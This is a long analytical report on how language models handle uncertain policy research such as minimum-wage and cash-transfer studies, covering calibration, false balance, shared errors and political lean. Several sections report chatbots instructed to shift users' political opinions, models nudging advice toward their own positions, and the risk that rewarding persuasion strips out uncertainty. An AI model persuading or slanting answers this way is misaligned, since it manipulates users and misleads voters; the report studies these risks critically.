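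The distinction between evidence and agreement is useful for the minimum wage, where there are many studies but little agreement. A model could write, "Dozens of studies suggest that past increases in the American minimum wage eliminated few jobs or none, but leading researchers still dispute this." If someone asked about doubling the minimum wage, the model should instead write, "There are few studies of increases this large, and their results differ."

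Readers who don't know the panel's definitions can misread its terms. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people took "very likely" to mean a probability much closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the numbers next to the words helped, both in these experiments and in a later study covering 24 countries. A model that uses such terms should write "very likely (at least a 90% chance)" or give only the number.

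### Manski's case against "incredible certitude"

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski argues that policy analysts routinely claim far more certainty than their evidence allows. They can always get a precise answer by making strong enough assumptions, but the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the answer. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility.

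One of Manski's main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which must estimate the cost of proposed laws. In March 2010 it projected that health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the figure depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would react to a law that hadn't yet passed. Manski calls such a number a conventional certitude, because everyone agrees to treat it as a fact without necessarily believing it.

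Manski also describes "dueling certitudes," in which two sides each publish a confident answer based on different assumptions. The minimum wage claims of "90% of studies" and "more than 80%" come close to this. A model that only quotes both figures hasn't told the user which assumptions separate the two sides.

In his own statistical work, Manski instead begins with what the data show under the weakest assumptions, then adds stronger ones openly. If nothing is known about the people who didn't answer a survey, all of them might have jobs or none of them might. In the Los Angeles pilot, 30% of recipients and 71% of controls didn't answer after a year, so the range of possible effects on employment is 101 percentage points wide, whatever the respondents said. Any narrower estimate from that survey depends partly on an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

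The same calculation gives a much narrower range for the OpenResearch trial, though perhaps a wider one than most readers would expect. If 4% of each group is missing, the survey estimate of a 2.3-point fall becomes a range from a 6.2-point fall to a 1.8-point rise, before allowing for chance. The upper end requires that every missing recipient had a job and no missing control did, which is hardly credible. Still, even this trial's surveys can't establish the direction of the effect without some assumption about the missing people.

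One objection to ranges like these is that they are too wide to be useful, which is obviously true for Los Angeles. An official still has to decide, and a 50-point rise in employment is not a realistic possibility. Manski replies that analysts should show how the answer changes as the assumptions get stronger, so that readers can decide how strong an assumption to accept. A chatbot can do this briefly: "If the people who left the study were like those who stayed, employment fell by about 4 points. More than half of the participants left, so this is a weak estimate."

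The other objection is that decision-makers won't accept a range. Manski retells a story in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range of forecasts and Johnson answers, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." But the Congressional Budget Office gave a range in 2019, when it estimated that a $15 federal minimum wage would eliminate 1.3 million jobs, with a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between about zero and 3.7 million. Finding out whether readers use such a range requires experiments.

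### Can models judge how strong evidence is?

To apply any of these systems, a model would first have to recognize strong evidence. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, June 2026) tested this with 22 open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. Each model read one-sentence medical claims, and a simple statistical program estimated the strength of the evidence for each claim from the model's internal state. The models also graded the evidence themselves as high, moderate, low or very low.

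The program picked the right grade for 47% of claims in the typical model. The models' own stated grades were right 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected by chance, and had almost no relationship to the correct grades. Six models couldn't give usable grades without examples. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain a signal about evidence strength that their answers don't reflect.

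That conclusion is somewhat overstated. Nearly half of the test claims had the grade "low," so a program that always answered "low" would have been right 49% of the time. A fairer measure is how well the program separates claims with a given grade from the rest, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The program scored about 72, so there was a real signal. But a program that only counted words and letter patterns in the claims scored 79 without using a language model. The signal also disappeared when the original program was tested on a rating system it hadn't trained on. It seems to have learned how people write about different kinds of studies, and little about how good the studies were.

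About 96% of the claims in the answer key came from single trials, which Tayebi Arasteh sorted by an automatic score for risk of bias. Trials in the middle band were graded "low" and those in the bottom band "very low." A person who saw only one sentence from each trial couldn't have given those grades either. The study is good evidence that nobody should trust a grade these models give to a claim on its own, but it doesn't show how well a model would grade a claim if it had the full paper.

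Newer models did better when they had data, though their stated probabilities were still poor. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one kind of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 results from related experiments and had to give the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis.

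Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that turned out to be supported. But on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if supported, 0 if not), neither did significantly better than someone who answered "50%" every time.

A model can rank claims well and still fail in this way. Suppose it gives 30% to a group of hypotheses of which 60% are true, and 10% to an equally large group of which 40% are true. It has correctly ranked the first group above the second, but its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The real models erred similarly, giving probabilities that were generally too low. A model's judgment of which claims have stronger support may therefore be more reliable than the probabilities it gives them.

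Igoe and colleagues improved an open model by rewarding it for accurate probabilities, and its best version scored 0.18. They then trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. Its overall level of confidence remained sensible, but it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true. Its confidence may have remained sensible only because half of the hypotheses in every area were true. It is therefore doubtful that training on biology would teach a model which minimum-wage studies to believe.

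Models could also read each study closely and fill in a checklist. Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, describe a system that compares published trials with their protocols and official registrations, then rates them from A to F. On 60 documents that experts had marked up, the information it extracted matched theirs for 221 of 242 items in trial protocols and 294 of 370 in published results. It did worst on some of the numbers that matter most here, matching 19 of 30 confidence intervals and 10 of 16 percentages, partly because many passages contained several numbers.

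Vowels and Cummins tested whether the system found the right information, not whether its final ratings were correct. Their results do show a problem with relying on one overall grade. Of the 280 papers that got an A, the system's separate checks for serious flaws ruled out 72 as evidence.

### Balance in the news and in chatbots

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favors one. It is an old problem in journalism, where reporters are supposed to be fair to both sides and quoting one person from each is an easy way to do it. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004) examined 636 articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural, long after most climate scientists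 had accepted the first view.

This kind of coverage changes what readers believe. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) had people read news articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. People who read an article presenting both sides were less sure that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think experts were divided, than people who read an article presenting only the evidence against a link.

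An experiment by the psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) is even closer to what chatbots do. Koehler told people how many economists on the University of Chicago's panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some people also read a comment from one economist on each side. They had the same numbers as everyone else but were worse at distinguishing claims on which economists nearly all agreed from claims that divided them. So if a model quotes one expert from each side, adding a percentage isn't enough to correct the false balance.

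The usual remedy for false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a journalist describes both positions but makes clear which one most of the evidence and most experts support. Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2022) found that a statement of this kind partly offset the effect of a falsely balanced debate about climate change. This approach works best when the evidence clearly favors one side. The evidence on the minimum wage doesn't, so a model that declared a winner to avoid false balance would overstate the support for that side.

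One way to check an answer for this is *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026). A model first splits the answer into short factual claims. It then compares each claim with each source document separately and decides whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. Many older measures accept a claim if any document supports it, but ConflictScore measures the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. A second score takes the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim and averages it over all the claims.

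Suppose a chatbot has retrieved four documents about the minimum wage and writes "raising the minimum wage doesn't reduce employment." Three documents support that and one contradicts it, so the claim counts as conflicted, with a ratio of one in four. If the chatbot instead writes "most studies find small job losses or none, but some economists find larger ones," all four documents support at least part of the sentence. Partial support counts as support, so the score no longer shows a conflict.

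Liu and colleagues asked three models to write short reports from documents that contradicted one another. Given a plain request, GPT-5.4 Mini wrote reports in which 51% of the claims were conflicted. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out disagreements lowered that share only to 50%, and raised Qwen3-32B's from 54% to 56%. The scoring may partly explain these results, because a fair sentence such as "A reports a loss, and B reports none" can be counted as two claims that each contradict a document.

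Showing models which claims the documents disputed, then letting them revise their answers, worked better. On a test of common misconceptions, this improved four models' scores by 1 to 4 percentage points. But one model changed a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore because several official-looking pages contradicted it. Importing and selling gum is illegal there, but chewing it is not.

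The main weakness of ConflictScore for policy questions is that it counts every document equally. If three web pages repeat one think tank's summary, that summary counts three times, and a sound trial counts no more than a press release. An answer would probably also score well for saying "studies disagree about whether the minimum wage reduces employment," since documents on both sides support that sentence. The score therefore can't detect false balance, though it can detect when an answer ignores contrary evidence.

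### When "studies disagree" is the right thing to say

Saying "studies disagree" is informative when sound studies of the same question conflict. Research on California's fast-food minimum wage is close to such a case. A model could write: "Two teams studied the $20 minimum wage. One estimated that it reduced fast-food employment by 2.7%, and the other found no reduction." A reader then learns what the studies disagree about and by how much.

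The phrase misleads when studies only appear to conflict, as with Baby's First Years and the OpenResearch trial. It is equally misleading when one study is much less sound than the other, as with the Los Angeles pilot and the OpenResearch trial, because it makes them sound equally reliable.

Even when studies really disagree, most of the evidence may be on one side. If nine sound studies find a small effect and one finds a large one, the model should say so, then explain whether there is any reason to take the outlier seriously. Sometimes there is, as with the reanalysis of the 1970s income experiments. How much space an outlier deserves in an answer depends mainly on how good that reason is, and only partly on how many studies contradict it.

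### What readers do with stated uncertainty

Experts often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, that tested this with a total of 5,780 people. Participants read figures such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the number, some also saw a range, and some saw a sentence explaining that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

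People noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed as a numerical range or in a vague sentence. The range lowered their trust in the number and its source only slightly, while the vague sentence lowered it more. This is a good reason to write "between 1 and 7 points" instead of "estimates vary," which is also less informative.

Readers also respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed dozens of experiments on uncertainty in science communication. Error ranges usually had no effect or a positive effect on readers' trust and beliefs, but reports of disagreement among scientists usually had a negative one. A model that writes "experts disagree" when an estimate only has a wide error range therefore misdescribes the evidence in a way that is more likely to reduce readers' trust.

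People should trust weak evidence less, so keeping readers' trust as high as possible is the wrong goal. Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2021) gave people information about whether eye protection helps prevent COVID-19. Those told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective. Those told nothing about its quality reacted much like those told it was high. So if a chatbot doesn't mention the quality of the evidence, users will probably assume it is good.

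Officials who are given a range may also need help interpreting it. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt, of the OpenResearch trial, and Aidan Coville ran experiments with policymakers, aid workers and researchers, many of them at World Bank workshops. They asked participants what effect they expected a program to have, showed them a study's results and asked again. Policymakers responded more to good news than to bad. They also paid too little attention to the width of the confidence interval, so an imprecise study could change their minds nearly as much as a precise one.

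Including the interval in an answer is honest, but many readers won't adjust for it, so a model can also explain in words what it means. For the smallest imaginary trial in the first section, whose interval included zero, the model could write, "This study was too small to show whether employment rose or fell."

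## When people treat a model as an authority on policy

A columnist who misreads a study misleads the readers of one newspaper, and a columnist at another paper may read it correctly. If one language model answers millions of people, a mistake in its account of the study may reach all of them.

This worry assumes that people rely on a model's answers and that those answers resemble one another. If both are true, mistakes won't cancel out across many users the way they would if each person had asked a different adviser and the advisers had erred independently.

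Suppose *N* officials each ask a different adviser how much a cash program reduces employment. Each adviser's error has a standard deviation of σ (sigma), and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ (rho), which runs from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Then:

typical error of the average answer = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *N*)

If 100 advisers' errors each have a standard deviation of 4 points, their average answer is typically off by 0.4 points when the errors are uncorrelated, 2.2 points when the correlation between any two advisers' errors is 0.3, and 4 points when the errors are perfectly correlated.

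A model could therefore make each official's estimate more accurate and still make the average of their estimates less accurate. If the model's typical error is 2 points, each official gets a better estimate than a human adviser would have given. But the officials all share that error, so their average is also off by 2 points, while the average from 100 independent advisers would have been within 0.4. This matters for elections and legislative votes, which combine many people's judgments into one decision. It matters less to a city deciding on its own program, because another city's opposite mistake doesn't improve that decision.

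Human advisers were never independent of one another either. For decades, reviewers repeated the same small estimates from the 1970s income experiments, and Riddell and Riddell now dispute those estimates. The useful comparison is therefore between the correlation (ρ) among economists and the correlation among models, but nobody knows either number for policy questions.

### How many people ask

*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that far fewer, 13%, get news from chatbots.

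In a second Pew survey, of 5,273 adults in October, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, which corresponds to about 21 million American adults. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) lists candidates' positions and fact-checking among the most common purposes. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who go further and ask a chatbot which candidate to choose.

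In May, the polling firm Change Research found a higher figure, with 15% of voters planning to seek political information from chatbots. The firm recruited people through online ads and text messages, so its sample may include too many heavy users of technology. People also don't always do what they plan. In the same survey, 68% expected to use news articles. But *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) points out that many more voters will see AI-written summaries above their search results, even if they never open a chatbot.

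These polls show that millions of Americans ask chatbots about politics, and that for most voters a chatbot is at most one source among several. None of the polls included a question about whether people use chatbots to learn what research has found about a policy.

### Whether people act on the answers

The best evidence that people follow a model's advice comes from personal finance. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied an investment platform that introduced an assistant running on ChatGPT and Gemini. Investors who adopted it moved 7.6 percentage points toward index funds and away from individual stocks, as standard theory recommends. The investors chose when to start using the assistant, so some may already have been planning this change.

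*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) avoided that problem with a randomized trial of about 4,000 Americans in July. One group was told the recent inflation rate. Another talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group got both, and a control group got neither. Because the trial varied beliefs and advice separately, the researchers could test whether the same change in expected inflation led to different spending among people who had talked to the AI.

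Participants mostly asked the AI about their household budgets, and it generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how their expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But their uncertainty about inflation, their explanations of it, and their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same.

People can evidently adopt a course of action from a short conversation without learning much about the subject. That is worrying for questions about policy research, where the uncertainty is often the most important part of the answer. But the trial is only indirect evidence about such questions, because participants wanted help with a budget, and many of the conversations may have contained nothing that would change how sure a person was about inflation.

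### Replacing the president's economists

A few advisers can influence policy more than millions of voters. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama. *Robot economists' rise* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), published on October 23, describes an interview in which Furman imagined running the council today and choosing between current AI systems and 20 staff members who had PhDs or were working toward them. He said he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems."

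Furman added that the council would still need people to attend meetings and talk to the press and Congress, but that this was a fraction of its work. Furman went further a week later in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), writing that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did. AI could also have done 95% of Furman's own work as a junior staffer in the Clinton years, which was mostly short analyses, memos and drafts of speeches.

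Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, collected the replies:

- Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said that its work is highly bespoke. Officials want to know how a jobs report fits the president's agenda and that day's trip to Iowa, and Bernstein doubts that AI will ever be good at reading the room.
- Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where senior economists will come from if nobody hires junior ones. Members of Furman's staff went on to found the Yale Budget Lab and to run economic policy at the Treasury.
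- Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in President Trump's first term, has built AI tools at two federal offices. Better and faster research increased the demand for it, so the offices needed more economists.

Furman had already conceded part of Bernstein's point. Sahm's point would hold even if the AI's analysis were perfect. Only Mulligan's reply draws on direct experience, but it doesn't contradict Furman, because Furman was estimating how many people it would take to produce the council's old output, and Mulligan's offices produced more than that.

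None of the three disputed that the analysis would be accurate, and none raised the problem of shared errors. Someone on a staff of 35 might know that the Los Angeles cash pilot lost most of its control group, but a staff of ten is less likely to include that person. Furman expects the remaining staff to talk constantly with outside economists who would challenge their ideas. That is a sensible safeguard, but it becomes much weaker if those economists ask the same model.

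Furman also told Irwin and Brown that output from a system with fact-checking agents is "completely reliable." Furman is more careful in *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, the website that presents five papers Claude wrote from short prompts, and warns there that nobody has verified the papers and that they may contain mistakes. The system behind them fixes its analysis plan before it sees any results and traces every number and quotation to a source. These checks should catch an invented number, but they could easily pass a real one from an outdated abstract, because the number would match its source.

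### How similar the answers are

Models can agree with one another far more than people do. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained four models to read a short description of a management study and predict which of four journal tiers had published it. They gave journal editors and junior researchers the same task.

They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.50 to 0.60 between pairs of models and 0.03 to 0.05 among the people. If each judge used the four tiers equally often, two models would give the same answer for 63% to 70% of the studies and two people for 27% to 29%, compared with 25% by chance.

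The four models learned from the same records, so this probably overstates how much chatbots from rival companies agree. But those companies also train their models on much of the same public text.

Differences in how people word their questions make a model's answers less uniform. For *AI Financial Advice*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, a representative sample of people wrote their own requests for advice to GPT-5.2. The recommendations differed systematically by gender, financial literacy and experience with AI. Men and women received different advice on how much to hold in stocks, and two-thirds of that difference arose because they wrote different prompts. The rest appeared when the researchers changed only the gender label.

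So a single model doesn't give everyone the same answer, but this variation cancels errors only if it is unrelated to who is asking. If opponents and supporters of the minimum wage word their questions in ways that lead to different answers, each group still shares an error. The earlier section on one-sided evidence gives some reason to expect this.

### Which way the models lean

A shared error does more damage if it always points in the same political direction. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) tested for this by asking models to score economic policies from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). Each scenario gave a high or low value for each of seven policy outcomes, such as growth and unemployment. With 128 combinations for each of five policies, there were 640 scenarios, and GPT-4o mini scored each one 100 times.

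| Outcome set to its high value | Change in the average score |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Inequality | −14.3 |
| Risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| Public debt | −9.0 |
| Inflation | −7.1 |
| Growth | +2.9 |

Chupilkin then tested one of the policies, a fiscal stimulus, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Unemployment had the largest effect on all five models, ranging from 12 points for Haiku to 42 for Sonnet.

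Chupilkin concludes that the models lean left. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because the models' ranking of outcomes depends on how much each one varied. The high and low values for growth were only 1.5 percentage points apart, and a wider gap would presumably have moved growth up the ranking. Chupilkin also didn't compare the models with human economists, many of whom would put unemployment near the top as well.

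The scenarios also specified each policy's effects, so the experiment measured how the models weigh outcomes and can't show whether they misjudge the evidence. These weights don't imply a position on the minimum wage either. Giving heavy weight to avoiding unemployment counts against an increase if the model predicts job losses, but giving heavy weight to reducing inequality counts in favor.

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku to vote yes or no on proposals. On five topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination, free trade and the safety of genetically modified food, every model sided with the experts. On contested topics, such as raising the minimum wage, the models' votes leaned liberal.

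The models could not answer "it depends," as a careful adviser might on most of the contested proposals. A forced vote can therefore reveal a lean that would hardly show in an ordinary answer.

A second part of the study is closer to how people use an adviser. The researchers invented 100 American voters and asked each model to predict how they would vote, then to estimate which vote would serve each person better. When the long term counted most, the votes moved toward the model's own position. For GPT-4o, the share of votes matching its position on contested topics rose from 63% to 83%. Someone who asks "what would be best for me?" may therefore get more of the model's opinion than someone who asks what people like them tend to think.

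All the models in these two studies are now several generations old, and today's may lean less, or differently.

### How far a chatbot can move opinion

Newer models have been better at changing people's minds. In an earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to argue for positions on three issues, including opposition to raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15. Across the three issues, a conversation with the chatbot was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement.

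*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the minimum wage test with seven later models, as part of two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. In August 2025 the chatbots argued against the $15 minimum. In November they argued against whatever view the participant already held. The table shows how many percentage points each conversation moved support in the chatbot's direction, compared with people who had no such conversation.

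| Developer | August model | Shift | November model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 13.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 14.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 10.7 |

The average shift in August was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign advertisement. The advertisement figure is uncertain because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers estimated the effect by adjusting a result from their earlier study. The comparison on immigration is more reliable because both groups took part in the same experiment. The chatbots moved opinion on immigration by 20.3 points, while a video moved it by 13.5.

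Better models may explain only part of the change since the earlier study. The newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much in a typical conversation, 614 words compared with 281.

The effects in the 2026 paper are large for a seven-turn conversation, but they were measured immediately afterwards. In the earlier study, a little over half of the chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks.

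The experiments show what a model can do when someone tells it to persuade. Nearly all the chatbots complied, although Claude once declined and discussed both sides instead. A user who simply asks about the minimum wage hasn't given that instruction, so the table doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary answers.

The researchers also had GPT-5.2 rate the conversations for ten techniques. Conversations in which the chatbot acknowledged uncertainty or trade-offs were less persuasive, while citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference. The link between hedging and lower persuasion is only a correlation, since the chatbots may have hedged more with people who were already resisting. If hedging does make a chatbot less persuasive, a developer that rewarded persuasive answers would train its model to leave out the uncertainty.

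### What a policy does and whether it is worth it

As with guaranteed income, studies can estimate how a $15 minimum wage would affect employment, but whether the higher pay is worth any jobs lost is a question of values.

Take the earlier example of 100,000 low-wage workers whose pay rises by 10%. With Dube and Zipperer's median own-wage elasticity of −0.13, 1,300 of them lose their jobs. If they all earned $25,000 a year, those who keep their jobs gain $247 million in total and those who lose them give up $32.5 million. The gains are 7.6 times the losses. With an elasticity of −0.5, the gains are only 1.9 times the losses. (This ignores taxes, benefits, higher prices and the chance of finding another job.)

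Economists can argue about whether the ratio of dollars gained to dollars lost is 7.6 or 1.9, but they can't say how much a dollar lost by someone who becomes unemployed should count against a dollar gained by someone who gets a raise. A person who counts the lost dollar three times as heavily would favor the increase if the ratio is 7.6 and oppose it if the ratio is 1.9. Someone who counts the lost dollar ten times as heavily would oppose the increase in either case, without disputing any of the research.

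A model can slip from reporting evidence to making a value judgment within a sentence or two. Asked whether minimum wages reduce employment, it might write, "Most studies find small job losses, so the benefits outweigh the harms." The second half of that sentence rests on an unstated judgment about how much a lost job matters. The model could make the same mistake in the opposite direction by writing, "Minimum wages eliminate some jobs, so they hurt the people they are meant to help." A better answer would give the likely losses and gains, then explain that the choice depends on how much weight the user puts on each.

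Developers' published rules roughly separate questions of fact from questions of values. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should use evidence from reliable sources on factual questions and give context without taking a stance on moral ones. Where there are several views, models should give each attention in proportion to its support. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, limits Claude's reticence mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it.

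A July 2025 US executive order requires the models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires them to be ideologically neutral, and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The three texts imply nearly the same answer about how a $15 minimum wage would affect jobs, which is to report the range of findings and say the effect is uncertain. They differ more on what counts as a violation. The executive order bans intentional slant, so a lean that a model picked up from its training text might not violate it. Anthropic's rule allows reticence where evidence is ambiguous, which could wrongly excuse a model for saying nothing definite about minimum wages, even though dozens of studies make very large job losses from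 past increases unlikely.

### Knowing what not to read

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, has a more basic objection. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that an important part of expertise is knowing which papers to ignore. Scientists learn this by spending years with other scientists and finding out whose work to trust, but a language model has only the text.

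In one test, several models were asked to write up an imaginary discovery by LIGO, an American gravitational-wave detector: a black hole 1,000 times as heavy as the Sun, circling a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star can't be much heavier than 2.5 Suns. None noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO to identify such a pair.

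Collins and colleagues accept that models usually give the mainstream answer in technical subjects, because mainstream science dominates the internet. On basic questions about gravitational waves, the standard version of ChatGPT 5.1 gave answers that agreed with those of their experts. Models have less of this protection on the minimum wage, because no single view dominates the research and advocacy groups write many of the easiest pages to find. A model that can't filter out what it should ignore is therefore at greater risk of error in economics than in established physics.

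One reply to Collins is that a community's judgment leaves written traces that a model can learn from. Gong and colleagues weren't answering Collins, but their results bear on the point. The best model they trained predicted the right journal tier for 59% of the management studies. The editors' majority vote was right for 42%, and 11 leading models without that training averaged 31%.

That only partly answers Collins. The descriptions left out each study's methods and results, so the trained models were predicting the prestige of an idea rather than whether a finding is true. If journals prefer striking results, a model that learns from their choices could learn that preference too. The untrained models' low score also supports Collins, since they are closer to the models the public uses.

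The human judges' near-zero agreement is a bigger problem for Collins, because it suggests that experts share less of this judgment than the objection assumes. But ranking respectable studies is much harder than rejecting fringe ones, and Collins and colleagues are mainly concerned with the fringe.

Some of what insiders know about policy research is published, such as the attrition in the Los Angeles pilot. But Neumark and Shirley had to ask other economists directly to learn that some no longer believed their own minimum-wage estimates.

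## Rival rules for presenting a new study, tested on two questions

No developer can give a language model 45 years among economists. But a developer can give it a rule for what to write when a new study disagrees with older ones, and there are four obvious candidates:

- *Wait for reviews.* Base the answer on published reviews, and describe a new study as a single study until a review covers it.
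- *Newest first.* Lead with the newest large study.
- *Side by side.* Report the old and new findings without a verdict.
- *Weighted judgment.* Give one answer that draws on all the evidence, and say how far the new study moved it.

### Wait for reviews

Wikipedia's volunteer editors already follow a rule like this in medicine. Wikipedia's medical sourcing guideline sums it up as "Cite reviews, don't write them." The best argument for it runs as follows:

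1. A single study is often wrong, even when careful researchers ran it.
2. Reviewers who know the whole literature can usually judge a new study better than someone who has read only that study.
3. Spreading a wrong finding does more harm than reporting a right one a year late.
4. So a source that millions of people consult should rely on reviews.

To support the first premise, the guideline cites attempts by two drug companies to reproduce published studies. Scientists at Bayer could reproduce only 20% to 25% of the prominent studies they examined, and scientists at Amgen reproduced 6 of 53. The guideline uses these figures mainly to warn about laboratory research, so they probably exaggerate the risk of trusting a large randomized trial of a policy.

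Despite its motto, the rule also lets editors mention a large trial with a surprising result if they make clear that it is one study. The guideline's example is a trial of selenium and vitamin E, which people had expected to prevent prostate cancer. At first, an editor should write that "a large study published in 2010" found no such benefit, and mention the earlier belief. Once reviews agree, the wording becomes "Neither vitamin E nor selenium decreases the risk of prostate cancer." If no review appears in a reasonable time, the editor should delete the mention of the study.

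But reviews disagree too. Corinth and Mayhew found that the four largest randomized American cash pilots with published employment results reduced employment on average. Seven months later, Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviewed more than 40 pilots and concluded that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment." On the minimum wage, Dube and Zipperer describe the typical effect on jobs as fairly modest, while UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026) stresses that most of the American research finds lower employment.

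Wikipedia's editors partly answer this by preferring independent sources to advocates. An archived copy of their guideline *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)* adds that the newest review doesn't automatically deserve more weight. A newer source of lower quality doesn't replace an older, better one.

Those filters would rightly exclude the Economic Security Project's memo. Some of its figures compare recipients with a control group, but others don't. For example, it reports that employment in a Seattle pilot rose from 37% to 66%, but gives no figure for similar people who got no money. By that method, the OpenResearch trial would count as a 14-point gain in employment, although the control group gained slightly more.

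The memo cites the OpenResearch trial only for the finding that single parents were less likely to hold two jobs and spent more time with their children. Among all recipients, Vivalt and colleagues found that extra time went mainly to leisure, and they ruled out even small changes in childcare time.

The same filters don't settle the minimum wage question, because academic economists wrote the rival reviews. They don't shorten the wait for a review either. *Guaranteed Income In The Wild* (Landry 2024) summarized the American pilots within five months of the OpenResearch trial's release, but Corinth and Mayhew's review took 19 months. In the meantime, a model would have to rely on the exception for surprising large trials.

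### Newest first

The case for leading with the newest large study is simpler:

1. Newer studies can use better data and methods, and can correct mistakes in older ones.
2. Larger studies have less chance error.
3. A short answer has room for only one study.
4. So that study should be the newest large one.

California's fast-food minimum wage shows how this rule would work. In July 2025, Clemens, Edwards and Meer, in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, estimated that employment fell 2.7%, or 3.2% after adjusting for earlier trends. In April 2026, Fortune reported on a new Berkeley working paper that found an 11% rise in weekly wages and no loss of jobs. The paper used different data, including payroll records from Square and job postings from Glassdoor.

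In *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, Dube (2026) then ran 32 versions of the analysis on official data. The own-wage elasticity ranged from −0.29 to +0.26, so the sign depended on the method. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) is a later revision of the July paper, still dated 2025. It discusses Dube's results and puts the employment loss at about 3.5% after two years.

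Users of a model that always led with the newest paper would have read, in under 18 months, that the law reduced employment, then that it didn't, then that the effect was unclear, and then again that it reduced employment.

Chance alone can produce such reversals. In the earlier invented example, the true job loss was the same small size in every minimum-wage study, but only 17% of the studies found a statistically significant effect. A model that reported only whether the newest study was significant would change its answer after 28% of new studies (2 × 0.17 × 0.83).

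News coverage can have the same problem. *Don't get distracted in the debate on cash transfers*, an article in Harvard Kennedy School's Student Policy Review, criticizes a New York Times podcast for devoting an episode to Baby's First Years with little about other research. The writer, who used to work for a charity that gives people cash, believes many listeners concluded that "cash doesn't work." Although that is a guess, and much of the article's own evidence comes from poorer countries, its complaint about the missing context is fair.

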